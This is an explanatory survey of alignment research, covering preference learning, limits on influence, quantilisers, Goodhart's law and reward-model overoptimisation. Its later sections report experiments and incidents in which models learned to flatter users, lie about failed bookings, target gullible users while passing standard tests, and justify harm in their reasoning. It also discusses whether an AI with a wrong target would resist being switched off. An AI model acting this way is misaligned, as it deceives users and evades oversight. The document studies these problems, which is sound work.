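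Russell and Yudkowsky also discussed this in a short exchange on Astral Codex Ten. Russell objected that a method for learning preferences is real progress even if it needs more work, just as an algorithm for square roots is progress over guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed, but said this doesn't help anyone switch the AI off if the method turns out to be wrong. Russell still thinks the AI would allow itself to be switched off, for the reasons in the original paper.

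Yudkowsky seems to be right about an AI that has settled on a wrong target, because nothing in the game gives it a reason to stop. How much this matters depends on how wrong the target is. If the AI is unsure between many possible targets and the right one is among them, it will tend to find it, and people have time to notice mistakes while it is asking, but its uncertainty does not protect against an error it considers impossible.

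### A budget for changing someone

An AI that chooses at random or regularly asks Ana directly can still change her until she agrees with it. *Constructive Alignment* lets the AI pursue its best estimate of a person's wellbeing, but only within five limits on how it may affect them. It calls these limits meta-preferences, although the researchers chose them and Ana might have chosen different ones.

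| Limit | What it requires | What it might forbid for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The AI must not set her immediate wants too strongly against her deeper commitments | Filling every evening so that she never calls her sister |
| Reflective endorsement | When the period ends, she should not strongly wish that it had gone differently | Moving her into a shared house she comes to hate |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences may move only so far from what they would otherwise have been | Turning her into a hermit |
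| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors behind her preferences must not grow | Convincing her that the choir dislikes her |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the AI is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open | Persuading her to sell her flat |

Bounded influence is the most precise of these. At each time *t*, the AI compares the preferences it expects Ana to have under its policy with those it expects under some baseline policy, and calls the distance between them Δ(*t*). It must satisfy

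Δ(*t*) ≤ δ for every *t*, and Σ Δ(*t*) ≤ B

As written, the first condition limits how far Ana may ever be from the baseline, however slowly she gets there, although it is supposed to limit the speed of change. The second is supposed to limit the total change, but it counts a lasting change again every week. If joining a choir moves her preferences by one unit and they stay there, a budget of 100 runs out in less than two years. The formula also compares only averages. A policy with an even chance of making Ana much more sociable or much more solitary could leave the average unchanged and use none of the budget.

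Better formulas could fix these faults by comparing the whole range of people Ana might become and limiting the change from one week to the next. Choosing the baseline is harder. If the baseline is what would happen without the AI, every improvement that depends on the AI counts against the budget, and Ana's slow drift towards expecting no visitors counts as normal. The proposal includes the caveat that such a baseline is inadequate where a person's existing path is harmful, as in addiction. Its suggested baseline for education is a human tutor, so Ana's could be a good friend.

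An AI that maximises within limits will also tend to use whatever those limits allow. If making Ana a slightly more generous rater raises its score and uses little of the budget, it will do that first. The limits would keep the damage small, which is much better than an AI that can turn her into anyone. A budget also lets Ana join the choir, which one possible version of her could veto under ParetoUD.

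### Caring without searching for the best score

The proposals so far limit an AI that still ranks plans by a score. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, questions whether an agent with values has to rank plans that way.

Turner doesn't believe that he would ruin his brother's life if he became vastly more intelligent, though his care for his brother is surely imperfect. When he imagines improving himself, he finds that he would refuse any improvement that he expected to make him harm his brother. But the argument that any imperfection in a value becomes ruinous under strong optimisation implies that he would ruin his brother's life. If he is right that he wouldn't, then either his care is perfect in whatever sense the argument requires, or the argument is wrong.

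Turner accepts the statistics behind the worry. Suppose a raffle winner can choose a book worth 10 or one of many widgets worth 1 each, and the winner's estimates of the widgets are noisy, with a standard deviation of 4. The highest estimate will average about 7 among ten widgets but about 14 among a thousand, so with a thousand the winner will probably take a widget instead of the book. Turner answers that someone who understands this won't choose by taking the highest estimate. A person who loves their brother thinks of a few things that might help him and distrusts a plan that looks too good, rather than listing a trillion plans and carrying out the one that appears to help him most.

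Turner presents the argument partly as a dialogue with an imagined Yudkowsky. This Yudkowsky objects that evolution spent many generations building care for relatives into human brains, and that people can't search hard enough for the errors to matter. Turner replies that evolution explains where the care came from but not how it works, and that billions of people who care about one another are the only examples of general intelligence anyone has been able to study. He later called his presentation somewhat confused, but published it anyway.

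The example counts against the claim that every imperfect value leads to disaster. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because Turner can only predict from introspection what he would do with powers nobody has had. It also doesn't show how to build an AI that cares about Ana in this way. Training that rewards high scores could favour wide searches even if the developers had hoped for an AI that cares more as a brother would.

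### Stopping before the breaking point

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) proposes a limit on training. A trained model almost never does exactly what its training objective rewards, because the model has limited capacity, the data are finite, and the training procedure finds only an approximate solution. The objective is also an imperfect version of what the developers want. The paper concludes that optimising a general-purpose AI ever harder for its objective will at some point start to make things worse, and that nobody can locate this point in advance. It therefore recommends that developers stop training early, with a safety margin, or limit the model's size so that it can't be optimised beyond a certain point.

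This argument supports caution better than it supports any particular limit. If nobody knows where the breaking point is, a developer can't tell how large a margin to leave, and could stop too late or give up useful improvements unnecessarily. Limits on training also do little to restrict optimisation afterwards, because even a modest model can generate a million plans for Ana and carry out the one that scores highest.

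Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, puts the limit in the rules a model follows while it works. The draft ranks human control above finishing a task, so a model must fail the task rather than work around a rule. If the only way to end Ana's loneliness by Friday is to read her neighbours' private messages, and a rule forbids this, the AI has to report that it failed. No gain in her score can outweigh the rule, whereas a large enough gain could always outweigh a penalty. But the draft can't protect anything its rules don't mention, and Microsoft had not yet used it in training. METR's results with o3 show that telling a model not to cheat is sometimes not enough.

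### What restraint costs

The loss in score from restraint is easiest to see for a quantiliser. The scores for Ana's plans followed a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If the baseline has that distribution, the average score for each value of *q* is as follows.

| *q* | Average score | Expected harm, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | The same as the baseline |
| 0.1 | 68 | 10 times the baseline |
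| 0.01 | 77 | 100 times the baseline |
| 0.001 | 84 | 1,000 times the baseline |
| 0.000000001 | about 111 | A billion times the baseline |

The first tenfold increase in permitted harm adds 18 points, the second adds 9 and the third adds 7. On these numbers, a cautious setting gives Ana much of the benefit with a small fraction of the risk, which seems worthwhile for a wish as modest as hers.

Quantilising works much less well for problems that people hardly ever solve, because its bound on the probability of harmful actions applies equally to brilliant ones. If only one in a billion of the things a researcher might try would cure a disease, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 would find the cure at most once in ten million attempts. An AI that instead waits for a person's approval can work only as fast as the person can judge its proposals. These limits therefore remove the superhuman abilities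 that some people would want a superintelligence for.

Competition makes the limits hard to keep. A company could raise its assistant's average score from 77 to 84 by changing *q*, and its customers would notice the better plans long before anybody noticed that the ceiling on harm had risen tenfold. A rival that kept the old setting would lose customers and get no visible benefit from its caution. Maier and colleagues note that the leading developers are pursuing more autonomous systems because of their economic, scientific and military potential. A limit binding on every developer would be easier to maintain than a voluntary one, but somebody would have to check compliance, and outsiders can't see how a developer has set *q*.

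### Ana and an AI that holds back

Suppose Ana's AI is a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01, and its baseline is what considerate people do when a friend tells them she is lonely. It would probably suggest a choir, a neighbour who sings, or a trip to see her sister. If one considerate person in 100,000 would secretly pay people to visit her, the AI would do so at most one time in 1,000. It would almost never get her sister dismissed, because considerate people almost never do that.

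The AI would ask Ana before approaching her sister's employer about a job on the next street, and she might say that her sister should decide. If it proposed something stranger, such as a town that couldn't function without her, the AI would learn much less from her answer and would do better to drop the idea. It would also track how she was changing. A choir might make her fonder of company, as a good friend might have. If she started to lose interest in her sister, the AI would compare this with how she would probably have developed with a good friend, and hold back if the difference was too large.

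By December, Ana would probably be less lonely than she was in January, though friends would still cancel and some evenings would be dull. She might reasonably wonder why a machine that could do almost anything had found her a choir. If she then sincerely told it to stop holding back, that would also be a stated preference, and an AI that obeyed it would be the AI in the original thought experiment.

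## Does a small error in the target become a large loss?

Whatever target Ana's AI had would match her values imperfectly, and the AI would maximise it if she told it to stop holding back. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009), even a slight mismatch could ruin the result.

Grace's *But exactly how complex and fragile?* asks which small differences matter. Yudkowsky's examples remove an entire ingredient of a good life, but a target could instead weigh every ingredient 2% too heavily or too lightly. Researchers have since proved several results about which errors matter, and in these the average size of the error matters less than how large it can get where a search ends up.

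### Why a search finds the errors

Turner's raffle showed that the highest of many noisy estimates is probably too high. *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example in which the search also favours the least reliable estimates. Of ten possible actions, five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a losing one about 90% of the time, because the estimates for the losing actions vary much more. Yudkowsky calls the same effect in an AI's target Goodhart's curse. An AI that maximises the target tends to choose outcomes that the target overrates, even if it isn't trying to exploit the target's errors, and the overrating grows as it searches more outcomes.

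An AI could correct for this by discounting high estimates in proportion to their uncertainty. That works if the AI knows how uncertain each estimate is. If it misjudges the uncertainty, a wide search will favour the outcomes where the AI is most overconfident.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways a measure can fail. The raffle shows the regressional effect, in which selecting for a high score on any inexact measure also selects for error.

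An extremal effect occurs when selection pushes the world into a region where the measure no longer tracks the goal. Suppose *h* hours of company a week are really worth 10*h* − *h*²/4 to Ana. She has never had more than four hours, and in that range a target of 10*h* looks nearly right. At four hours it gives 40, and the true value is 36. An AI that maximises 10*h* fills all 112 of her waking hours. The target is then 1,120 and the true value is −2,016. Twenty hours would have been worth 100. In this case the developers fitted too simple a formula to ordinary weeks. The relationship between the measure and the goal can also change at an extreme, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows.

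The other two effects involve interference. In the causal effect, acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal, as when a teacher improves test results by changing the marks. In the adversarial effect, other people exploit the measure, as in the well-known story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

### When half of the score is real

Random error does surprisingly little harm in the simplest case. Let V be how much better a plan really is for Ana than the average plan, and let the target be U = V + X, where X is the error. Assume that V and X are independent and that both follow a bell curve with mean zero and the same variance. If a plan scores *u*, nothing distinguishes V from X, so the two have the same expected value. They must also add up to *u*. Therefore

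E[V | U = *u*] = *u*/2

If the value V and the error X have equal variance, half of the score is real value, however high the score is. In general, the real share is σ²(V) / (σ²(V) + σ²(X)). If the error has nine times the variance of the value, only a tenth of the score is real value, but a higher score still means a better plan on average.

The scores of Ana's plans averaged 50, with a standard deviation of 10. If half of that variance is error, the best of ten plans scores 65 but is really worth about 58, and the best of a billion scores 111 but is really worth about 80. With a perfect measure, the search of a billion would have found a plan worth 93, so she loses 13 points to the error, but her plan is still much better than the best of ten.

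El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this a very weak form of the law. Among the highest-scoring plans, the correlation between score and value falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. Errors like these would not cause a large loss, however hard the AI searched.

### When the error has a heavy tail

The reassurance depends on how quickly large errors become rare, which on a bell curve is very quickly. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that a value at least four standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least five above. A very high score therefore usually combines a fairly good plan with a fairly large error, because a plan good enough or an error large enough to produce that score alone would be much rarer. If V and X both have a standard deviation of 1, a total of 10 is about nine million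 times as likely to come from 5 + 5 as from 9 + 1.

A heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, produces extreme values much more often. Suppose the probability densities of V and X both fall in proportion to 1/*x*⁴. A total of 10 is then about 60 times as likely to come from 9 + 1 as from 5 + 5, so one of the two parts usually supplies nearly all of a high score. That part is the error if the error's tail is heavier than the value's.

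Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, when the error is independent of the value, the result depends on how heavy the error's tail is. If it is sufficiently heavier than the value's tail, then as the required score rises, the expected value of the plans that reach it falls back to the average of all plans, so in the limit the search achieves nothing. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the value has no upper limit, the expected value instead rises without limit.

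"Catastrophic" is a strong word for the first result, because as long as error and value are independent, selecting for a high score can't leave Ana worse off on average than picking a plan at random. The result would still be a loss for someone who would otherwise have had the best of ten plans.

The decline can begin early. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an error whose standard deviation was only 1/256 of the goal's but whose tail followed a power law. As selection became stricter, the expected goal rose at first, then dropped sharply towards its starting value. Among the top-scoring options, those with higher scores tended to be worse. Under the power law they used, errors larger than some amount *x* exceed it by two thirds of *x* on average. If the required score is 2, an option worth 1 needs an error of at least 1 and scores 2.67 on average, while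 an option worth 0 needs an error of at least 2 and scores 3.33 on average.

From such cases they derive a rough rule for when to stop. If the correlation between measure and goal is ρ, selecting a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the rule allows selection no narrower than the top 14%, and safely choosing the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is too strict for some distributions. In one of their examples, where both the goal and the error had power-law tails, the harm began only at about the best option in four million. If the goal's tail was heavier than the error's, the measure became more reliable as selection became stricter.

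All these results assume that the size of the error doesn't depend on how good the plan is. Without that assumption, even light-tailed errors can remove most of the benefit. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The target's scores are exact for plans more than one standard deviation from average, and have normally distributed errors with mean zero for the mediocre plans in between. A mediocre plan with a large positive error reaches a very high score far more often than a superb plan does, so the expected value of the top-scoring plans never exceeds one standard deviation above average, however hard the AI searches. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse case, in which the error has the same mean and variance for every plan but a heavier tail for worse plans. Maximising the score then makes the expected outcome worse without limit.

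Ana's case could easily be of this kind. Her evening rating is probably accurate for a dinner with her sister, but it could be very wrong for a building full of paid companions, and a wide search would find plans like the second.

### When the target omits something

An omission is a systematic error, so it needs a different model. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned Russell's point about omitted variables into a theorem. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The AI's target includes only some of these attributes.

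Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's wellbeing. The overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and wellbeing at 7 each, for a total of 16, and that nothing can fall below zero. An algorithm that maximises only revenue and engagement at first increases the total, because those two started low. The total can rise to 20, with every attribute at 5. But the algorithm continues past that point because revenue and engagement can still increase. It ends with about 7.1 each for those two and nothing for the others, a total of about 14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the total eventually fell below its starting point whichever two attributes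 the designers chose to maximise.

They first prove that if the AI settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. That state may still be acceptable, as a total of 14 might be. Their main theorem shows that the loss can be unlimited when no feasible amount of the included attributes can make up for an unlimited fall in an omitted one. If the omitted attribute can then fall far enough, optimising the target pushes the person's wellbeing below any given level. They also show that the person can end up better off by changing the target at regular intervals as the omitted attributes run low, but this requires an AI slow enough to correct.

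A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected to this model's assumption that improving one attribute always uses up resources that another could have had. This rules out free improvements, which are common in real life. For example, someone who has been sleeping on the floor for no reason can move to their bed and be better off in every respect. An AI could make many such improvements before it had to sacrifice anything, so the theorem is weaker as a description of the early stages. A superintelligence would presumably run out of free improvements eventually, and the theorem describes what it would do after that.

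*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neth (2026) found the work insightful but limited, because it considers only targets that leave attributes out. A target can also be simpler than a person's values while still responding to everything they care about.

Cross and colleagues took up that suggestion and found that including every attribute is not enough. In their example, a restaurant's owners train an AI to value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, better ingredients mean fewer meals. Every combination on the boundary of what the budget allows is the best one for some target that increases with both attributes, including the combination that serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely. The AI will at least reach a combination where neither attribute can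 improve without harming the other. The possible harm depends on how much the owners dislike the worst of these combinations.

### When the target is wrong about only a few states

A target could match a person's values exactly in almost every state of the world and be wrong about the rest. Cross and colleagues ask how few wrong states are enough for a catastrophe. They call a target catastrophic if maximising it ever harder drives the person's expected value to the worst possible level, whatever the starting point or optimisation method.

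Suppose the person values each state between 0 and 1 and considers none of them perfect. If the developers tolerate even one wrong state, the target can be catastrophic, because it can match the person's values everywhere except the worst state and give that state a perfect score. If the person considers *m* states perfect, a catastrophic target must also underrate all of those, so it needs at least *m* + 1 wrong states. This second result assumes that the person's values take at least three different levels. With 1,000 states, 99 of them perfect, a catastrophic target must be wrong on at least 100 states, or 10%. People who would be fully satisfied by many different outcomes are therefore safer.

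In one example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction. Both trains can go straight on, either one can turn, or both can turn and crash.

| What the trains do | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

To see how the harm grows with optimisation pressure, they use a Boltzmann optimiser, which has the same form as the formula for Ana's choice between the call and the house, with the power *k* in place of β. If *p*(*x*) is the starting probability of state *x* and *g*(*x*) is its score, then the new probability is

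P(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) · exp(*k* · *g*(*x*))

With equal starting probabilities, the junction gives these results.

| Power *k* | Chance of a crash | Expected score on the AI's target | Expected value to people | The same, if the target were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

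At power 1, people lose only 0.01 compared with no optimisation, so a short trial might not reveal a problem. The AI's own score doesn't reveal it either, because it rises steadily throughout.

Four states are easy to check one by one, but every extra switch doubles the number of combinations. Cross and colleagues proved a more general result for a world that varies continuously. The developers may require that, over whatever range of cases they sample, the target has only a small probability of being off by more than some tolerance. However small they make the probability and the tolerance, some catastrophic target still meets the requirement. It matches the person's values almost everywhere but has a narrow spike at the worst state.

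### When the error is small everywhere

A spike has to be tall. If the target is never far wrong about any outcome, a short argument limits the loss. Let *e* be the largest error anywhere, so that |U(*x*) − V(*x*)| ≤ *e* for every outcome *x*. Let *b* be the outcome that is really best and *c* the one the AI chooses. Then

V(*c*) ≥ U(*c*) − *e* ≥ U(*b*) − *e* ≥ V(*b*) − 2*e*

The first and last steps follow from the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because the AI chose the outcome with the highest U. The AI's choice is therefore at most 2*e* worse than the best possible outcome, no matter how many outcomes it searched.

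At the junction, the AI's error about the crash was 1.0, so the bound guarantees nothing. If no error exceeded 0.15, the AI might score going straight at 0.75 and turning the second train at 0.85. It would then choose the turn and lose 0.2, which is within the limit of 0.3, and it could never choose the crash. When Ana has a lot to gain, the bound allows for large errors without leaving her worse off. If her present life is worth 50 and the best plan 90, the target could be wrong by up to 20 points about everything.

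The bound also partly answers Grace's question. Suppose an outcome's value runs from 0 to 100 and is a sum of non-negative ingredients. If a target gets every weight wrong by up to 2%, it is off by at most 2 points for any outcome, so optimising for it loses at most 4 points. But omitting an ingredient can cause an error as large as that ingredient's whole contribution. An AI might therefore do well if its target gives boredom slightly too little weight, but might not if the target omits boredom entirely.

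The theorems about spikes and the bound are both correct, but they describe different errors. The dispute over fragility depends on whether a target's error is small everywhere or only in the cases somebody has checked. Training and testing provide evidence about the checked cases, but to draw conclusions about the rest, developers have to assume something about how the target behaves between the checked cases. If neither the target nor Ana's values could change abruptly from one plan to a similar one, checks on an evenly spaced grid would limit the error everywhere. But if a plan has 20 features, each with ten possible settings, there are already 10²⁰ combinations to check.

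### Existence and likelihood

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they show only that catastrophic targets exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They describe the spiked target as not particularly natural and expect most targets that pass a strict test to serve people well. Estimating the risk requires knowing how often training produces each possible target. Training tends to produce simple functions, which might make isolated spikes rare. But a simple function can still be wrong in a smooth, systematic way far from the training data, like the target that kept rewarding Ana's hours of company. Cross and colleagues still conclude that developers should limit optimisation, for example with quantilisers, rather than rely only on checks before release.

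Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, go further and give conditions under which catastrophe is the expected result. They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary goal rearranges the world into something nobody wants. They count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between these two outcomes.

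They then ask how much information about the designer's preferences a target must contain to stay above that threshold. The minimum number of bits is

(1/*p*) · D(*v* ‖ *w*)

Here *p* is the highest probability, averaged over the environments the AI might face, with which it could bring about any particular outcome. The threshold is *v*, and *w* is slightly above the value of maximising an arbitrary goal. D measures how different two coins are if they land heads with probabilities *v* and *w*. The factor 1/*p* arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, so has to identify enough good ones that some will be.

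If *v* is 0.5 and *w* is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the target needs at least four million bits. Each choice between two options supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least four million comparisons. A large company could collect that many, but Ana could not. If *p* is one in a trillion, nobody could collect enough. Marklund and colleagues think the realistic figure is far higher still. For an AI that maintains an organisation's software, they suggest terabytes for each outcome and millions or billions of outcomes.

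The theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. But people generalise when they learn one another's preferences. Anyone who knew that Ana would hate secret rent discounts for her visitors could guess what she would think of secret gifts. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes that share the same value, and argue that the number of bits could remain enormous. They still assume that one group reveals nothing about the next, and leave other forms of generalisation to future work. Since modern AI is good at generalising, the theorem doesn't yet show that a well-trained target would fail.

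They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. If some of the equally safe starting policies are better than others, even a very small amount of information about the designer's preferences can produce an improvement, provided the AI optimises gently enough. The same kind of target can ruin the outcome if the AI optimises too hard.

### Experiments with reward models

Researchers can observe this in language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then optimise a language model to score highly on it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied how far that score would drift from what people really wanted. Because asking people about every answer would have been expensive, the researchers used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model instead. They trained other reward models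 on examples it had labelled, then optimised answers against those models while tracking the gold-standard score.

The gold score rose at first and then declined. As Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, restate it, the curve for reinforcement learning is

R(*d*) = *d* · (α − β log *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's behaviour has moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and the amount of data used to train it. For best-of-*n* selection, where the system generates *n* answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, Gao and colleagues used *d* in place of log *d*. With α = 2 and β = 1, the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4 nats (one nat is about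 1.44 bits) and falls to zero at about 55 nats.

In these experiments, the usual penalty for departing from the original model produced no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors have a heavy tail, no limit on divergence is strict enough to stop a model from raising its score through error. Suppose an answer's error exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*³. A model could raise its chance of an error above one million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵. This would add at least 10 to its average score but create a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats, because the model would behave as before in 99,999 cases out of 100,000.

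Kwa and colleagues then tested two public reward models for heavy tails by scoring 30,000 strings of random text and, for one model, 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores mostly resembled a bell curve, though one set was ambiguous. They also searched for texts that would earn extreme rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that a chatbot using it 1% of the time would diverge by more than 13 nats, yet its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, so that the answers a reward model overrates most also tend to be bad. Their search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts and could have missed larger errors.

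The decline also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found that the same formula fitted the results of these methods well when GPT-4 judged the answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites work from 2023 to 2025 in which developers reduced the harm by combining several reward models or by scoring uncertain answers pessimistically.

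Their own study asks how much more optimisation a target can bear if it learns from more data. In their model, the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The possible gain is at most roughly

σ · √(2 · min(*K*, ln(*pM*)))

where *K* is the permitted divergence in nats, *M* is the number of comparisons people have made, and *p* is the share of possible answers relevant to a typical question. An answer that never appeared in a comparison is, as far as the AI can tell, only average. The best it can do is find the best answer among those that did appear, and the lead of the best of many grows very slowly with their number. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm of *pM*, further optimisation can't help and may do harm.

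Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold-standard model of 70 billion parameters and learned models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, optimised by choosing the best of up to 8,192 answers, and recorded the highest gold score each learned model could achieve. For the smallest model, a curve based on √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation, one based on log *M* explained 99.0%, and a straight line explained only 57%. The advantage of √(log *M*) was clearer for the larger models. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

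If the formula holds, collecting more data is an inefficient way to make a target safe to optimise. When data is the limiting factor, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to about the fourth power, so someone who started with a thousand would need about a trillion.

These experiments confirm that optimising an imperfect target can become counterproductive at levels of optimisation developers can reach today. They are weaker evidence that it can lead to ruin. Choosing the best of 8,192 answers amounts to 13 bits of optimisation, compared with 30 for choosing the best of Ana's billion plans. The experiments also produced only text, so even the worst answer couldn't have got Ana's sister dismissed.

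### What would settle it

Measuring the tail of the error would help, because the theorems give opposite predictions for light and heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang list this as an open problem. Very large errors are rare, so random checks would probably miss the largest ones. Showing with 95% confidence that serious errors affect fewer than one plan in a billion would take about three billion checks. The available samples are also usually biased towards easy cases, and researchers would have to find out whether the errors depend on how good the option is.

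Checking the options that a search selects would be more informative. Researchers could train several hundred targets separately on the same person's preferences, maximise each at increasing pressure, and have the person try the winning options. For each target, they would record whether the real value kept rising, levelled off, or fell below its starting level. The share that fell below that level would estimate how likely a catastrophic target is, which the existence theorems do not establish. Aouad and colleagues name human preferences as a natural next test of their law, since a gold-standard model is only a stand-in for a person.

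Such an experiment is feasible for small choices, like how Ana spends a weekend, but not for plans that would reshape the rest of her life, because she could try only one of them. For the small choices, it would show whether the losses grow smoothly enough to extrapolate to stronger optimisation.

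## Does training on approval already change what people want?

Chatbot developers already collect something like Ana's evening rating. Users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or pick the better of two answers, and developers use the results to train models that earn more approval. Such training could teach a model to exploit people, for example by flattering them, without changing what they want. A model could also change what its users want without being trained on their approval. Most studies so far address one of these effects but not both.

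### What a small model learned from simulated ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would learn to exploit people who rate it. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly every case. Language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones and fewer like the poorly rated ones, then repeated the cycle with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

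| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the failure, which the user can't see | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
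| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy setting, the simulated users already wanted to do something harmful, so the model only had to agree with them. The advice setting comes closer to changing what someone wants. Its users hadn't decided whether to try smoking, for example, and the model learned to encourage them because they would then give the model better ratings later in the conversation. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic, since its users had a good experience whenever they made the harmful choice.

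Most real people would presumably give a bad rating to a chatbot that told them to take drugs. The researchers therefore divided the users in the therapy setting into two groups. Some had descriptions implying that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and these users rewarded encouragement of their harmful plans. The others were independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their plans, while giving everyone else proper advice. It also learned to do this when the two groups' descriptions differed in ways other than gullibility.

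Training on ratings pushes a model to encourage the 2% of users who are susceptible and advise the other 98% well, because treating everyone the same way would lose the approval of one group. This split also makes the problem hard to find. Someone who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal the problem either, since the model scored about the same on them as it had before training.

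One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, in some runs as much as 75% of it. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

The researchers also had a second AI remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged users from making them, asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The second AI flagged the lies but not the discouragement, so those conversations stayed in the training data with their good ratings. In the therapy and political settings, the second AI removed most of the harmful conversations, but the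 model learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that remained.

The researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, although it had not been trained on written reasoning. It nearly always justified its harmful answers as good for the user, so the reasoning is a poor guide to whether a model is exploiting someone. The reasoning also may not show how the model reached its answer.

The experiment shows that this kind of training finds whatever weaknesses the ratings contain. The same thing happened with models of up to 27 billion parameters. The experiment can't show how many real people have such weaknesses, because the researchers wrote them into the simulated users. It is also weak evidence about slow schemes to change someone. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not increase much.

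### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Real users have rewarded a milder behaviour that the field calls "sycophancy", the habit of pleasing people at the expense of the truth or their interests. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that people used through ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

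OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct and safe. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this signal, combined with other changes involving memory and newer data, weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Since several things changed at once, nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings alone.

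Approval also influenced the decision to release the model. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' opinion and later called this the wrong decision.

At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company noticed the problem within about two days and took roughly another day to restore the old model. Wiener thought people could still make this kind of correction if the machine was slow enough. The update was in use too briefly for anyone to learn much about whether it changed what people wanted.

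### Flattery and usefulness in the same ratings

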